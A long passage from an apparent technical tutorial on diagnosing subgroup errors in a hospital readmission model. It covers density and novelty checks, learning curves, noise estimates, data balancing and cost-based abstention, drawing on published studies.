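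They tested this on four materials datasets and one synthetic dataset, leaving whole clusters of rows out of training to create unfamiliar cases. Error generally rose with dissimilarity. They then shuffled one dataset's labels so the features could not predict them, and the model did worse than guessing the average at every level of dissimilarity. Pure noise therefore produces high error in both dense and sparse regions. The method worked slightly better with 25 or 50 features than with larger sets of up to 1,000. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) used the same method and found that both predictions and error bars became less reliable as dissimilarity increased.

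Researchers can also estimate density from a network's learned features. In *Cluster-based machine learning potentials to describe disordered metal-organic frameworks* (2025), low density in a model's learned features was associated with higher error, most clearly for structures outside the training set. *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory Provide Efficient Geometry-Aware Measures* (2026) found that distance in the model's learned features predicted error better than distance in any of four other descriptions of a molecule. The review *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) reports that one density measure closely matched the disagreement among models trained on different subsamples. A hospital that already measures disagreement may therefore learn little more from density.

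Learned features can hide under-representation because the network learned them from the same sparse data. A network trained only on adults has no examples from which to learn what distinguishes a child, so it might place a child next to a small adult, where the density would look normal. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) found that networks had weaker representations of visual concepts in classes where those concepts were rare in training. Features from a model trained on much broader data are a useful second check.

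Another option is to test how well a network can reconstruct its input. *Molecular deep learning at the edge of chemical space* (2025) trains one model both to predict a molecule's properties and to reconstruct the molecule, and treats poor reconstruction as a sign that the molecule is unfamiliar. Across more than 30 datasets, reconstruction error reliably predicted how well the classifier performed. Reconstruction probably helps because the network has to keep details that it could ignore if it only predicted properties.

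### Features never seen in training

Distance and density use only the model's existing features, so they miss relevant facts that are missing from the training data. Elstner and Potthast (2026) studied this with a synthetic population in *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making*. Each of 400 people had a list of characteristics relevant to a decision about them, and the system used only those shared by at least 2% of people. A person's fit score was in effect the share of their characteristics that the system used. For example, someone with 29 characteristics scored 0.69 if the system used 20 of them.

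They then added 100 newcomers, 79 of whom had at least one characteristic that nobody in the training population had.

| Never-seen characteristics | People | Average fit score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 0.938 |
| One | 33 | 0.907 |
| Two | 31 | 0.867 |
| Three or more | 15 | 0.838 |

Most of this decline is simple arithmetic. A typical person had 29 characteristics, so if one of them is new to the system, the expected score is 0.938 × 28/29, or 0.906. The score also doesn't measure error, since the subgroup with the highest average score, 0.939, had the lowest accuracy, 0.633.

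Counting values that do not appear in the training data is still easy and useful. Data-processing software often turns an unknown ward code or a new drug into a row of zeros, and later checks cannot detect the original value. The hospital should count new codes before that step.

### Rare and hard objects in Waymo's data

*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) describes work at the self-driving company Waymo on finding rare objects. The detector draws 3D boxes around vehicles using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. About 96% of the vehicles were between 3 and 7 metres in size, and the detector did much worse on larger ones, such as trucks and flatbed trailers.

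A common way to choose what to label next is to train several detectors and pick the objects they disagree about. But detectors also disagree about cars that are far away or mostly hidden, because few laser points hit them. Labelling more such cars would not help much, since the points contain too little information. Jiang and colleagues call these objects "hard" and objects with few similar training examples "rare".

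They tried two ways to find rare objects. One takes the objects that five detectors disagree about most and discards any that have 200 or fewer laser points or are at least 50 metres away. The other estimates rarity directly:

1. Train a detector on the labelled scenes.
2. Run it on labelled and unlabelled scenes, and extract its learned features for each object it detects.
3. Compress the features with principal component analysis and rescale them.
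4. Fit a normalising flow, a reversible network that turns each object's features x into a point z in a standard bell-shaped distribution.
5. Score each object's rarity as −log p(x), where

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The last term corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around x. For example, if a single feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the flow is z = x/2 and the correction is log ½. An object at x = 0 has a rarity of 1.6, and an object at x = 4 has a rarity of 3.6. Earlier researchers had found that flows fitted to raw pixels could assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, so Jiang and colleagues used learned features instead.

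To test the methods, the researchers kept the human labels for a random 10% of the training scenes and hid the rest. They then used each method to choose 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those remaining, whose human labels would be revealed. A track is one object followed through a scene. Working down from the highest-scoring object, they added the human labels for each object's whole track and dropped overlapping detections. They used a program to label the other objects, then retrained the detector on all the labels.

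| How they chose the tracks | Share of objects over 7 metres |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, with hard objects removed | 24.6% |
| Flow model | 30.6% |
| Flow model, with hard objects removed | 31.9% |

Removing the hard objects nearly doubled the share of large vehicles found using disagreement. Another test used the hidden labels to pick objects that the detector got wrong or was unsure about. This favoured hard objects and did not improve the detector.

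The combined method raised average precision on large vehicles from 43.6 to 57.1 out of 100, a relative gain of 30.97% over a detector trained on the same 10% of human labels plus automatic labels for the rest. That baseline had no extra human labels, so the gain reflects both having more labels and choosing them well. With equal budgets, the rarity methods still improved the detector more than disagreement did. Doubling the budget for extra human labels to 6% was enough to match a detector trained on all the human labels, which scored 60.2.

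The labelled scenes were a random sample, so the ratio for large vehicles was about 1, the same as for group C. More examples still helped a great deal, so a ratio of 1 is weak evidence that a group has enough data. A few of the rarest objects were mislabelled, which is another reason to check labels before collecting more data. Hospitals have no equally simple way to remove hard cases. The closest equivalent to a car with few laser points may be a record with most of its test results missing.

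### Combining difficulty and density

| | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Suggests too few examples, but the outcomes may be unpredictable or the model unable to fit them | Suggests chance, wrong labels, a missing feature or a model limitation, but a complicated rule may still need more rows |
| Easy | Suggests that the group follows the same rules as everyone else, but there may be too few audit cases to reveal the errors | Suggests that the model has learned the group, but the audit labels may contain the same mistakes as the training labels |

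Groups A and C are hard and sparse, while group B is hard and dense. However, whether a group counts as sparse or dense can depend on the measure. In the study by Du and colleagues, the materials with the highest force errors tended to be farther from the training data overall. But when compared by how unevenly each atom's neighbours are spaced, they overlapped more with the largest training set than the easiest materials did (0.84 against 0.57).

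The hospital can get a better hint by comparing patients within a group, for example by splitting group B's 2,000 audit patients into a denser and a sparser half. If the error rate is 30% in both halves, density does not explain the errors. If it is 20% in the denser half and 40% in the sparser half, a local shortage of data is plausible. The standard error of the difference is about 2 points for group B but 6.5 points for group C, which has only 100 patients in each half. A gap in group C would therefore have to be about 13 points to stand out. Even a clear gap would not prove a shortage, because patients with unusual combinations of illnesses may also be less predictable. To find out, the hospital has to add rows and measure the error again.

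## Testing the cause with more data, another model and more features

Before paying for more data, the hospital can estimate its effect by training the model on less of the data it already has. If a group's error rises when the model trains on half as many patients from that group, the error will probably fall with twice as many. If the error doesn't rise, the hospital can keep its current data and change the model, the group's weight or the features.

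### Group learning curves

To draw a learning curve for group A, the hospital keeps the 19,600 training rows from all other patients and adds 100 of group A's 400 rows, chosen at random. It trains the model, measures the error on group A's 500 audit patients, and averages the error over many random picks. It repeats this with 200 rows and with all 400. Chen and colleagues averaged 50 trials at each size. The hospital should also retune the model's settings at each size, because settings that suit 400 rows may overfit 100.

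Suppose group A's error is 50% with 100 rows, 38% with 200 and 30% with 400. The usual formula for such a curve is

error = floor + a × n^(−b)

where n is the number of training rows from the group, a sets how much error there is to remove, and b sets how quickly it goes. A floor of 0.10, an a of 4 and a b of ½ give 0.10 + 4/√n, which matches all three results to within half a point. It predicts an error of 20% at 1,600 rows.

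*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) explains when to expect this shape. Suppose a model masters each type of case as soon as one appears in training. If there are K equally common types, the share of cases still unmastered after n rows is about e^(−n/K), so with 100 types, about 2% remain after 400 rows. If a few types are common and many are rare, the share falls much more slowly, following a power law. For example, if the frequency of the k-th most common type is proportional to 1/k², the unmastered share falls roughly like 1/√n. Patients probably resemble the second case more.

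Chen and colleagues used such curves on 13,244 book reviews, predicting each rating from the text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and the mean squared error was 0.358 for those and 0.224 for books by men. Adding reviews in the same proportions reduced both errors but left a gap. The researchers then kept 1,939 reviews of books by men and increased the reviews of books by women from a tenth of that number to 1,939. The error for books by women fell far below that for books by men, so targeted sampling might eliminate the gap.

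The fitted floors in that study, 0.0011 and 0.0013, also suggest that noise does not explain the gap, but they are too low to be taken literally. A squared error of 0.0011 would mean predicting ratings to within about 0.03 stars from the text alone, and readers' ratings are surely less consistent than that.

### Why a flat curve is not enough

Groups B and C have flat curves. Group B's error is 30% with 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 rows, and group C's is 30% with 100, 200 or 400, so more rows of the same kind would probably help neither group. This 30% floor includes both noise and model limitation, and the curves do not show how much comes from each.

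In Chen and colleagues' study of intensive-care deaths, White patients made up 71% of the data, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3%. It was least accurate for patients recorded as "Other", who made up 15%. Differences in death rates did not fully explain the differences in accuracy either, since Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates (10.9% and 10.3%) but very different error rates. With more training data, error fell in every ethnic group and some of the gaps between groups narrowed.

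For cancer patients, however, the researchers estimated that more data would not reduce the error. They recommended collecting more features instead, such as laboratory results and a more detailed history. They may be right, but the flat curve doesn't establish it. Their model was a logistic regression on word frequencies in the notes, so a model that also used word order might have found useful information in the same notes.

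Retraining on resampled rows is a quick way to check for a shortage of data. Cooper and colleagues trained 101 models, each on a random draw with replacement from the same training set, and calculated the chance that two of them agree about a case:

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Here B is the number of models, of which B₀ predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes". A 50–51 split gives a score of about 0.5, and a unanimous vote gives 1. With random forests on the reoffending data, about half the test cases scored below 0.7. Low scores across a hard group suggest it needs more rows. Even when scores are high, the models may all be making the same mistake, so the hospital would still have to try other models.

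### The effect of other groups' rows

A group can also benefit from rows that belong to other groups. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore model the error of group g as

error = σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

where n_g is the number of rows from the group, n is the total number of rows, and δ is the floor. They give the example of a linear model in which every group follows the same rule but has its own baseline. Estimating the baseline takes rows from the group itself, while any row helps to estimate the rule.

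In the hospital's curves, the total stays close to 20,000 rows as the number from group A varies, so the second term barely changes and becomes part of the apparent floor. Some of group A's 10% floor might therefore disappear if the hospital collected data on more patients from other groups. It can test this by removing rows from those groups and checking whether group A's error rises.

Adding data from other sources can also make a model worse, and a learning curve drawn from a hospital's own patients does not predict the effect. Rolf and colleagues trained a skin-lesion model on several studies combined, then retrained it without the largest, which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 images. The area under the curve (AUC) on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no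 better than guessing. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) reports an even larger effect of the source. For one hospital, adding data from three carefully chosen hospitals cut the accuracy gap between its best- and worst-served groups from 33 points to 5, while adding a general mixture widened it to 41.

### How far to trust the forecast

Group A's three results fit very different floors almost equally well.

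| Assumed floor | b | Error at 200 rows | Forecast at 1,600 | Forecast at 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 38.7% | 18% | 11% |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 38.3% | 20% | 15% |
| 0.20 | 0.79 | 37.3% | 23% | 21% |

All three curves pass through 50% at 100 rows and 30% at 400. At 200 rows they differ by 1.4 points, which is less than the standard error of about 2 points on 500 audit patients. The hospital can be fairly confident that quadrupling group A's rows would help, but it doesn't know whether the error would eventually approach zero or stop at 20%.

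*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same problem in general terms. Uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further the forecast is from the measured sizes, and estimating the floor adds uncertainty that is linked to the other two parameters. Chen and colleagues found floors hard to estimate even on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer and could train on up to 131,072 rows.

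Rolf and colleagues' fits to US income data show how misleading a fitted floor can be. The floor was 16% for men and practically zero for women. But the exponent on the women's own rows was 0.018, so halving the part of their error that depends on those rows would take about 50 quadrillion times as many, which makes that part a floor for practical purposes too. In another experiment, the researchers drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews and used each to choose the best mix of two genres for a new dataset. The recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 4% for a dataset of 5,000 reviews, and from almost nothing to 82% for one of 40,000.

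The formula can also have the wrong shape. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) computed learning curves for 24 types of model on up to 265 tabular datasets, using standard settings. In about 14% of the curves, error rose at some point as data increased, or the improvement sped up instead of slowing down. These curves were much harder to fit. The problem was rare for gradient-boosted trees (1.9% of curves) and random forests (3.0%) but common for simple neural networks (27.9%), some of which improved suddenly at a certain training-set size. A flat curve is therefore more convincing from boosted trees than from a neural network. These curves were for whole datasets, and those for small groups may well be less regular.

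As a simple safeguard, the hospital can fit the curve without the largest size and check how well it predicts the result at that size. It would need more than three sizes, such as 50, 70, 100, 140, 200, 280 and 400. It should then report the range of forecasts from all the floors that fit reasonably well.

### Trying another model

When a curve is flat, the next test is to train a more flexible model on the same rows. For group B this cuts the error from 30% to 15%, so at least half of the original error was due to a model limitation.

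Chen and colleagues point out that this comparison works without knowing how much noise there is. Noise is the same for both models, so with squared error

error₁ − error₂ = (bias₁² + variance₁) − (bias₂² + variance₂)

The noise does not cancel exactly when two models' error rates are compared, because its contribution depends on how often each model gives the best available answer. But if the second model's true error rate is lower, part of the first model's error must have been avoidable.

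If a second model does no better on a sample, the cause could still be a model limitation, because a third model might do better. If a boosted ensemble, a neural network and a linear model all fail on the sample, that is stronger evidence of noise than if three boosted ensembles with different settings fail. Even then, all three might be missing a pattern that a model designed for sequences of hospital visits would find.

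A flexible model can also do worse on a small group because it needs more data. With 400 rows, it might do worse than a simpler model that it would outperform with 4,000. Yan and colleagues found that choosing a model by its results on small samples often failed when the models' learning curves crossed. Comparing the two models' whole curves is therefore better than comparing a single point on each.

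A joint model with more capacity is usually a better first choice than a separate model for each group. In preliminary tests, Chen and colleagues found that separate models increased the error in every group, because each model had fewer rows and could not learn from the other groups.

Trying many models creates the same selection problem as searching for hard groups. With group C's standard error of 3.2 points, the best-scoring of ten equally good models with independent errors would typically appear about 5 points better than it is. Models tested on the same patients tend to make similar mistakes, so the actual overestimate would be smaller, but the hospital should still confirm the chosen model's performance on new patients.

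### Giving the group more weight

Training normally minimises the average loss over all rows. Group A supplies 2% of them, so a model with limited capacity may reduce its average loss more by fitting the other 98%. To test for this, the hospital can multiply the loss on group A's rows by a factor and retrain. A common choice is the group's share of use divided by its share of the training rows, here 5%/2% = 2.5. Groups B and C would get a factor of 1, so the hospital has to try larger factors for them, such as 3 or 10.

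If the group's error falls, the original training procedure was neglecting the group. The hospital may then be able to fix the problem without spending anything, but it should check that error for everyone else has not risen by more than the group's error fell. If the group's error stays the same or rises, neglect was probably not the cause. Counting each of 400 patients 2.5 times adds no information about patients missing from the data, and it can make the model fit chance patterns in those 400 more closely.

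A fall can also mean that the penalty on complexity was too strong. In the earlier ridge regression example, a penalty of 100 shrank the estimate to 80% of the true effect with 400 rows. Giving each row a weight of four makes the 400 rows count as 1,600 against the penalty, which raises the estimate to 94%. A weaker penalty would also raise it.

Rolf and colleagues compared weighting with ordinary training at many different group shares. Weighting helped most when one group made up a very small share of the data. It made little difference to random forests on two tabular datasets and increased the error of a model that predicted book ratings. On the two image datasets, a method that minimises the loss of the worst-off group worked better than fixed weights. The mix of the training data had a more consistent effect than either method.

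### Adding a feature

If more rows, another model and different weights all fail to help, the records may lack a feature that matters. Suppose a nurse suspects that group C patients who live alone are more likely to return. The hospital can record whether each of the group's training and audit patients lives alone, retrain, and measure the group's error again. As a control, it should shuffle the new column among the group's patients and retrain again, since even a useless column can change the results slightly.

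If a third of the patients live alone, and 70% of them return compared with 10% of the others, the overall rate is still 30%. But the best prediction is now "yes" for those who live alone and "no" for the rest, which is wrong 17% of the time, so part of the error that looked like noise came from a missing feature.

A weaker feature can be useful without changing the error rate. If 45% of patients who live alone return and 22.5% of the others do, the best prediction is still "no" for everybody, and 30% of predictions are still wrong. But the average squared error falls from 0.210 to 0.199, because the predicted probabilities are more accurate. The hospital should therefore also measure squared error before it rejects a feature.

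Deciding which patients need more features is harder. *A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data* (Jin, Mazhude and colleagues, 2026) starts with each patient's most important feature and fills in the others with 100 plausible sets of values. It then adds known features until all 100 sets give the same yes/no prediction. Patients who need more than half of the features count as hard to predict.

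| Task | Hard patients | AUC, hard | AUC, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 24 hours on a ventilator after heart surgery | 262 of 1,848 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Death within ten years | 233 of 2,689 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

Jin and colleagues suggest that predictions for the hard patients may require variables that the models lack, but they did not test this by adding any. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the method tends to select patients whose risk is close to the decision threshold, and patients with similar risks are difficult to rank even for an excellent model.

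The threshold also caused some of the errors. The reported rates imply that about 75% of the hard patients in the second task died, so predicting death for all of them would have been right about 75% of the time, while the model was right 54% of the time. Moving the threshold costs nothing, so a hospital should try that before paying for a new test.

### Estimating noise directly

Estimating noise directly would show how much error a model could still remove. If a case has a true probability η of a positive outcome, the best prediction is wrong with probability min(η, 1 − η), and the noise in a group is the average of this over its cases. Labelling the same case several times can provide an estimate of η. For example, if two of five radiologists see a tumour in a scan, the estimate is 0.4.

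*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this method underestimates noise on average when there are few labels per case. If η is 0.3 for every case, the true noise is 30%, but the average estimate is 21% with three labels per case and 25% with five. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of labels per case, unless many cases are close to 50–50. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 labels per picture, Ushio and colleagues prove that the bias is below 0.3 percentage points, compared with a previous bound of 56 points.

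The extra labels also have to come from the same process as the originals. People chose the original CIFAR-10 pictures at full size, but the later labellers saw only the shrunken versions. Their labels were therefore less certain and gave a noise estimate higher than an actual model's error rate. The mismatch is worse for hospital returns, because asking five doctors whether a patient will return measures how much the doctors disagree, not how much the outcome depends on chance.

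A model's own probabilities cannot replace these tests. Even when calibrated, they give only an upper limit on noise, because any pattern the model missed gets counted as noise.

Nearest neighbours offer another estimate. If two patients have practically identical features and each has a 30% chance of returning, their outcomes differ with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. Working backwards from a neighbour error rate R, a lower bound on noise is

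(1 − √(1 − 2R)) / 2

and R itself is an upper bound. With R = 0.42, noise is between 30% and 42%. This assumes that the nearest neighbour is truly similar, so in a sparse group a shortage of data can look like noise.

Chen and colleagues estimated noise for men and women separately in their study of whether people earned over $50,000.

| Method | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 10% to 19% | 4% to 7% |
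| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.1% to 4.0% | 0.1% to 2.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | at most 29% | at most 13% |

The last two methods measure how far apart the features of high and low earners are. All three give men a higher upper bound, which fits the model's higher error rate for men. However, the first two ranges for men do not overlap, so at least one must be wrong. The finding that men's incomes are harder to predict is more believable than any of the percentages.

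The learning curves in that study show how more data affects the gaps in error rates, which the noise estimates could not show. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 rows, the gap between the model's miss rates for high-earning men and women shrank by 40%. With the full training set, the model missed 39% of the men and 45% of the women, and the fitted curves predicted a gap of 4 points with unlimited data. The false alarm rates were 11% for men and 3% for women, and the curves predicted that this gap would stay at about 8 points. The women's 45% miss rate has a margin of about 6 points either way, so the predicted fall in the miss-rate gap from 6 points to 4 is very uncertain.

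Different noise levels also make groups hard to compare. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that even a model that is the best possible for every group can perform better on some groups than others, because the groups have different distributions of risk. Balancing the data would not close such a gap.

### Does balancing the data close the gaps?

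Medical-imaging researchers have often tested whether models perform better on a group when it makes up more of the training data. The most informative study is *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The researchers retrained the last layer of models that had been trained on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, using sets of fixed size in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether all or none of the retraining images came from them. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when none of the retraining images came from that source.

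Neither a small share of the original data nor poor initial performance reliably predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share. Patients with medical devices, for instance, made up less than 20% of the original X-ray data but gained nothing when their share grew. The difference between the network's representations of two groups with the same diagnosis was a better predictor. Alloula and colleagues prove that if the probability of a representation falling in any given set differs by at most ε between the two groups, changing the mix of groups can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2ε more than it alters overall accuracy. With ε = 0.02, the limit is 4 percentage points.

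They then used this measure to predict what would help two large X-ray models. Balancing by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by camera view or procedure raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 points. A side view of the chest changes a network's input in ways that matter for the diagnosis, while a patient's sex apparently matters much less.

Despite these results, more rows could still help the other groups. The total was fixed, so every added image replaced one from another group. Retraining only the last layer also limits what a model can learn, and effects were up to ten times as large when the researchers trained the whole network. The hospital's learning curve adds group A patients without removing anyone, so it measures a different effect.

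Other studies found mixed results from balancing the training data. In *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI*, results for both Black and White patients were best when the training data had equal shares of each, but the test set had only 32 matched pairs of patients and most differences between races were not significant. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, which used patient records instead of images, found opposite effects in two small datasets. Balancing the sexes lowered accuracy from 84% to 76% for heart failure. For coronary artery disease, it raised accuracy from 86% to 88% and cut the share of women's cases that the models missed from 25% to 5%.

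Age seems to matter more in eye images. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* compares two models, one trained mostly on people under 70 and the other mostly on people over 70. In detecting diabetic eye disease, the first model's AUC was 0.073 higher than the second's for patients under 40 and 0.047 lower for those over 70. The two training sets also came from different places, so age may not be the only reason.

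Simply comparing accuracy with group size gives weaker evidence. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that accuracy was highest for the age group with the most X-rays, but the study did not retrain with a different mix. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), networks predicted patients' age, sex and race from tissue images. They recognised the largest age groups less well than the youngest and oldest patients, and balancing the data left the order of the groups largely unchanged. The task is unusual, but group size clearly did not explain accuracy in it.

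Adding suitable examples has worked in some cases. *FairGen* (2026) describes a method of generating synthetic medical images for groups with few real ones, which narrowed gaps mainly by improving results for the weaker group, in one case from 0.71 to 0.74. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a study in which further training on diverse images reduced an accuracy gap on darker skin. The review also warns that balancing demographic groups does not by itself remove bias, because lesion types and the way doctors confirm a diagnosis also differ.

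### Diagnosing the three groups

In the invented example, giving any of the three groups more weight changes its error by less than a point, but the other tests distinguish the groups.

| Group | Error with fewer and with all rows | More flexible model | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 38%, 30% (100, 200, 400 rows) | No clear gain | Too few examples |
| B | 30%, 30%, 30% (1,000, 2,000, 4,000 rows) | 15% | Model limitation |
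| C | 30%, 30%, 30% (100, 200, 400 rows) | 30% | Noise, possibly a missing feature |

Group A has too few rows. With 1,600 rows, the two most plausible curves predict error rates of 20% and 23%, or 100 and 115 errors among the 500 audit patients. That difference is less than two standard errors, so even after collecting data on 1,200 more patients, the hospital might not know which curve was right, though it would know that the error had fallen by 7 to 10 points.

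Group B needs a different model. We assumed in several earlier examples that its errors were pure chance, and the row counts were consistent with that, but the new model cuts them from 600 to 300. The hospital now has to draw a new learning curve for group B, because a more flexible model may be able to use rows that the old one could not.

The diagnosis of group C is the least certain, because it rests on 200 audit patients and on the failure of everything the hospital tried. The true error could have fallen from 34% to 30% between 100 and 400 rows without the hospital noticing. But if the error followed the curve 0.26 + 0.8/√n, 1,600 rows would reduce it only to 28%, so buying more rows would still be a poor choice. The hospital should ask the staff who treat these patients what the records leave out and test the most promising suggestions.

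## When to abstain in a hard region

It will take time to collect the records of 1,200 more group A patients and to find out what the records leave out about group C. In the meantime, the hospital is still discharging patients from both groups, so it needs a rule for when to use the model's prediction and when to abstain and pay a nurse to review the case. Retraining may make some of these reviews unnecessary later.

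### The cost rule

Suppose the model is wrong about a patient with probability p, a reviewer would be wrong with probability q, an error costs E and a review costs R. Predicting costs pE on average. Abstaining costs R for the review, plus qE for the reviewer's own errors. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when

pE > R + qE, or equivalently p − q > R/E

If an error costs the hospital $100 and a review costs $25, R/E is 0.25, so abstaining saves money only if the reviewers' error rate is more than 25 percentage points below the model's.

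| Group | Model's error rate | Reviewers' error rate (assumed) | Cost of predicting | Cost of abstaining | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | $30 | $25 | Abstain |
| B, old model | 30% | 0% | $30 | $25 | Abstain |
| B, new model | 15% | 0% | $15 | $25 | Predict |
| C | 30% | 30% | $30 | $55 | Predict |
| Everyone else | 5% | 0% | $5 | $25 | Predict |

Abstaining on group A saves $5 per patient, or $2,500 on the 500 audit patients. But if reviewers are wrong about 5% of these patients, the saving disappears, and at 10% the hospital loses $5 per patient. The hospital should therefore measure the reviewers' error rate first, for example by giving nurses 200 old group A files with the outcomes removed.

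Reviewers who have only the same records as the model are unlikely to do much better on group C. A nurse who also asks whether patients live alone has more information. Even if that cut the reviewers' error rate to 17%, as the extra feature did for the model in the earlier example, abstaining would cost $42, compared with $30 for predicting. The hospital should therefore predict for group C and show the ward the 30% chance of return next to the "no".

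If the reviewer is never wrong, this rule is known as Chow's rule, which *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes as a special case of deferring to a second decision-maker. For yes/no predictions, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule using c, the cost of a review as a share of the cost of an error. The model should predict "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, predict "no" if it is below c, and abstain in between. With c = 0.25, the hospital would abstain on patients whose chance of return is between 25% and 75%. If c is above 0.5, the hospital should never abstain, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

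The two kinds of error often have different costs. Suppose a missed return costs $100 and a false alarm costs $40. For a patient with a return probability of p, predicting "no" costs 100p and predicting "yes" costs 40(1 − p). Both exceed $25 only when p is between 25% and 37.5%, so the hospital would review far fewer patients. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule behind all these thresholds is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The hospital can at least check the model's probabilities against outcomes in the audit set.

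Costs may also be hard to state, or nurses may have time for only a fixed number of reviews. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) describe two alternatives in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*. One fixes the answer rate, the share of cases the model must answer, and minimises the error on those cases. The other fixes the acceptable error and answers as many cases as possible. To answer for 90% of patients, the hospital would set the threshold at the confidence level that 10% of held-out patients fall below.

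### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. Ambiguity rejection applies where the model cannot recover the relationship between features and outcome, either because outcomes vary among identical cases or because the model is too simple. Novelty rejection applies to cases that differ greatly from the training data. Group C is ambiguous, as is group B under its old model, while a child arriving at the hospital is a novelty. Group A falls in between, but *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines novelty to include regions with little training data, which would cover group A.

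The model's confidence can reveal ambiguity. If it gives a group C patient a 30% chance of return, the hospital knows that "no" is an uncertain answer. Confidence is a poor guide to novelty, because a model trained on adults may well give a child a 2% chance of return. To detect such a patient, the hospital needs a separate filter that looks only at the features, such as one based on the density measures described earlier. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any model and makes the reason for abstaining clear. But it cannot learn from the model's mistakes, so researchers typically use it only for novelty. The hospital should run the filter first and apply the confidence threshold to the patients who pass.

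The cost rule requires an error rate, which the hospital doesn't have for a kind of patient it has never seen. A sensible default is to abstain until there is evidence that the model's error rate is below 25%. The hospital can get that evidence from reviews if it also records what the model would have predicted and what happened to the patient. If the model is right about all of the first 11 children, its error rate is unlikely to be 25% or more, because a model with an error rate that high would have at most a 4% chance (0.75¹¹) of such a run.

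Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, show how much blind spots in the training data need to cost. Their algorithm takes labelled training cases and unlabelled cases from use. It considers every model in a chosen family that fits the training labels, and picks the cases to abstain on so that the worst of these possibilities costs as little as possible. With n training cases and n cases from use, its expected cost per case is at most

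α × D + 2d log₂(3n) / n

where an error costs 1, abstaining costs α, D measures how far the cases in use differ from the training data (from 0 to 1), and d is the complexity of the model family. Suppose 10% of cases in use come from a region missing from training, and the rest resemble the training data. D is then 0.1, and with α = 0.25 the blind spot adds at most 0.025, or $2.50 per patient at the hospital's prices.

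This guarantee assumes that the features fully determine the label and that some model in the family is exactly right, which is doubtful for patients. It is still useful because it shows that the loss can stay proportional to the size of the blind spot even if nobody knows where it is. Kalai and Kanade warn against using abstention as an excuse not to collect representative data.

### A threshold for each patient or a rule for the whole region

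The hospital can abstain on individual patients with high difficulty scores, or on everyone in group A. Suppose the model is wrong about 10% of one half of group A and 50% of the other half. Reviewing all 500 patients costs $12,500. If a score separates the halves perfectly, the hospital can use the model for the easier 250, where its errors cost $2,500, and review the rest for $6,250, a total of $8,750. But if the score is no better than chance within group A, the model is wrong about 30% of the 250 patients it answers for, and the total rises to $13,750.

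A score learned from data is least reliable where data is scarce. A second model that predicts the first model's errors would have few group A patients to learn from and no children. Estimating one error rate for the whole group takes much less data, and 500 audit patients are enough to estimate it to within about 4 points. A rule for the whole region is therefore safer when the region is sparse or when the model makes confident mistakes there, and it is easier to explain to the staff. A per-patient threshold is safer in a large, well-represented group with calibrated probabilities, because a blanket rule there would send many easy patients to review.

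The description of the region must also be tight. The loose ranges drawn around group A earlier covered 1,200 patients, and the model was wrong on only 15% of them. Reviewing all of them would cost $30,000, more than the $18,500 cost of the model's 185 errors.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) instead chooses predictions for small groups that are consistent with the broader groups they belong to, and abstains only where the evidence rules out every fixed prediction. This keeps most of the abstentions from falling on small groups. But it could be a mistake for a group like A, whose patients may not follow the same rule as everyone else.

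### How far abstention falls short of the ideal

A per-patient threshold works only as well as the ranking behind it. Suppose a model is right about a share a of all cases and answers a share c of them. If its ranking put every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one, its accuracy on the answered cases would be

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

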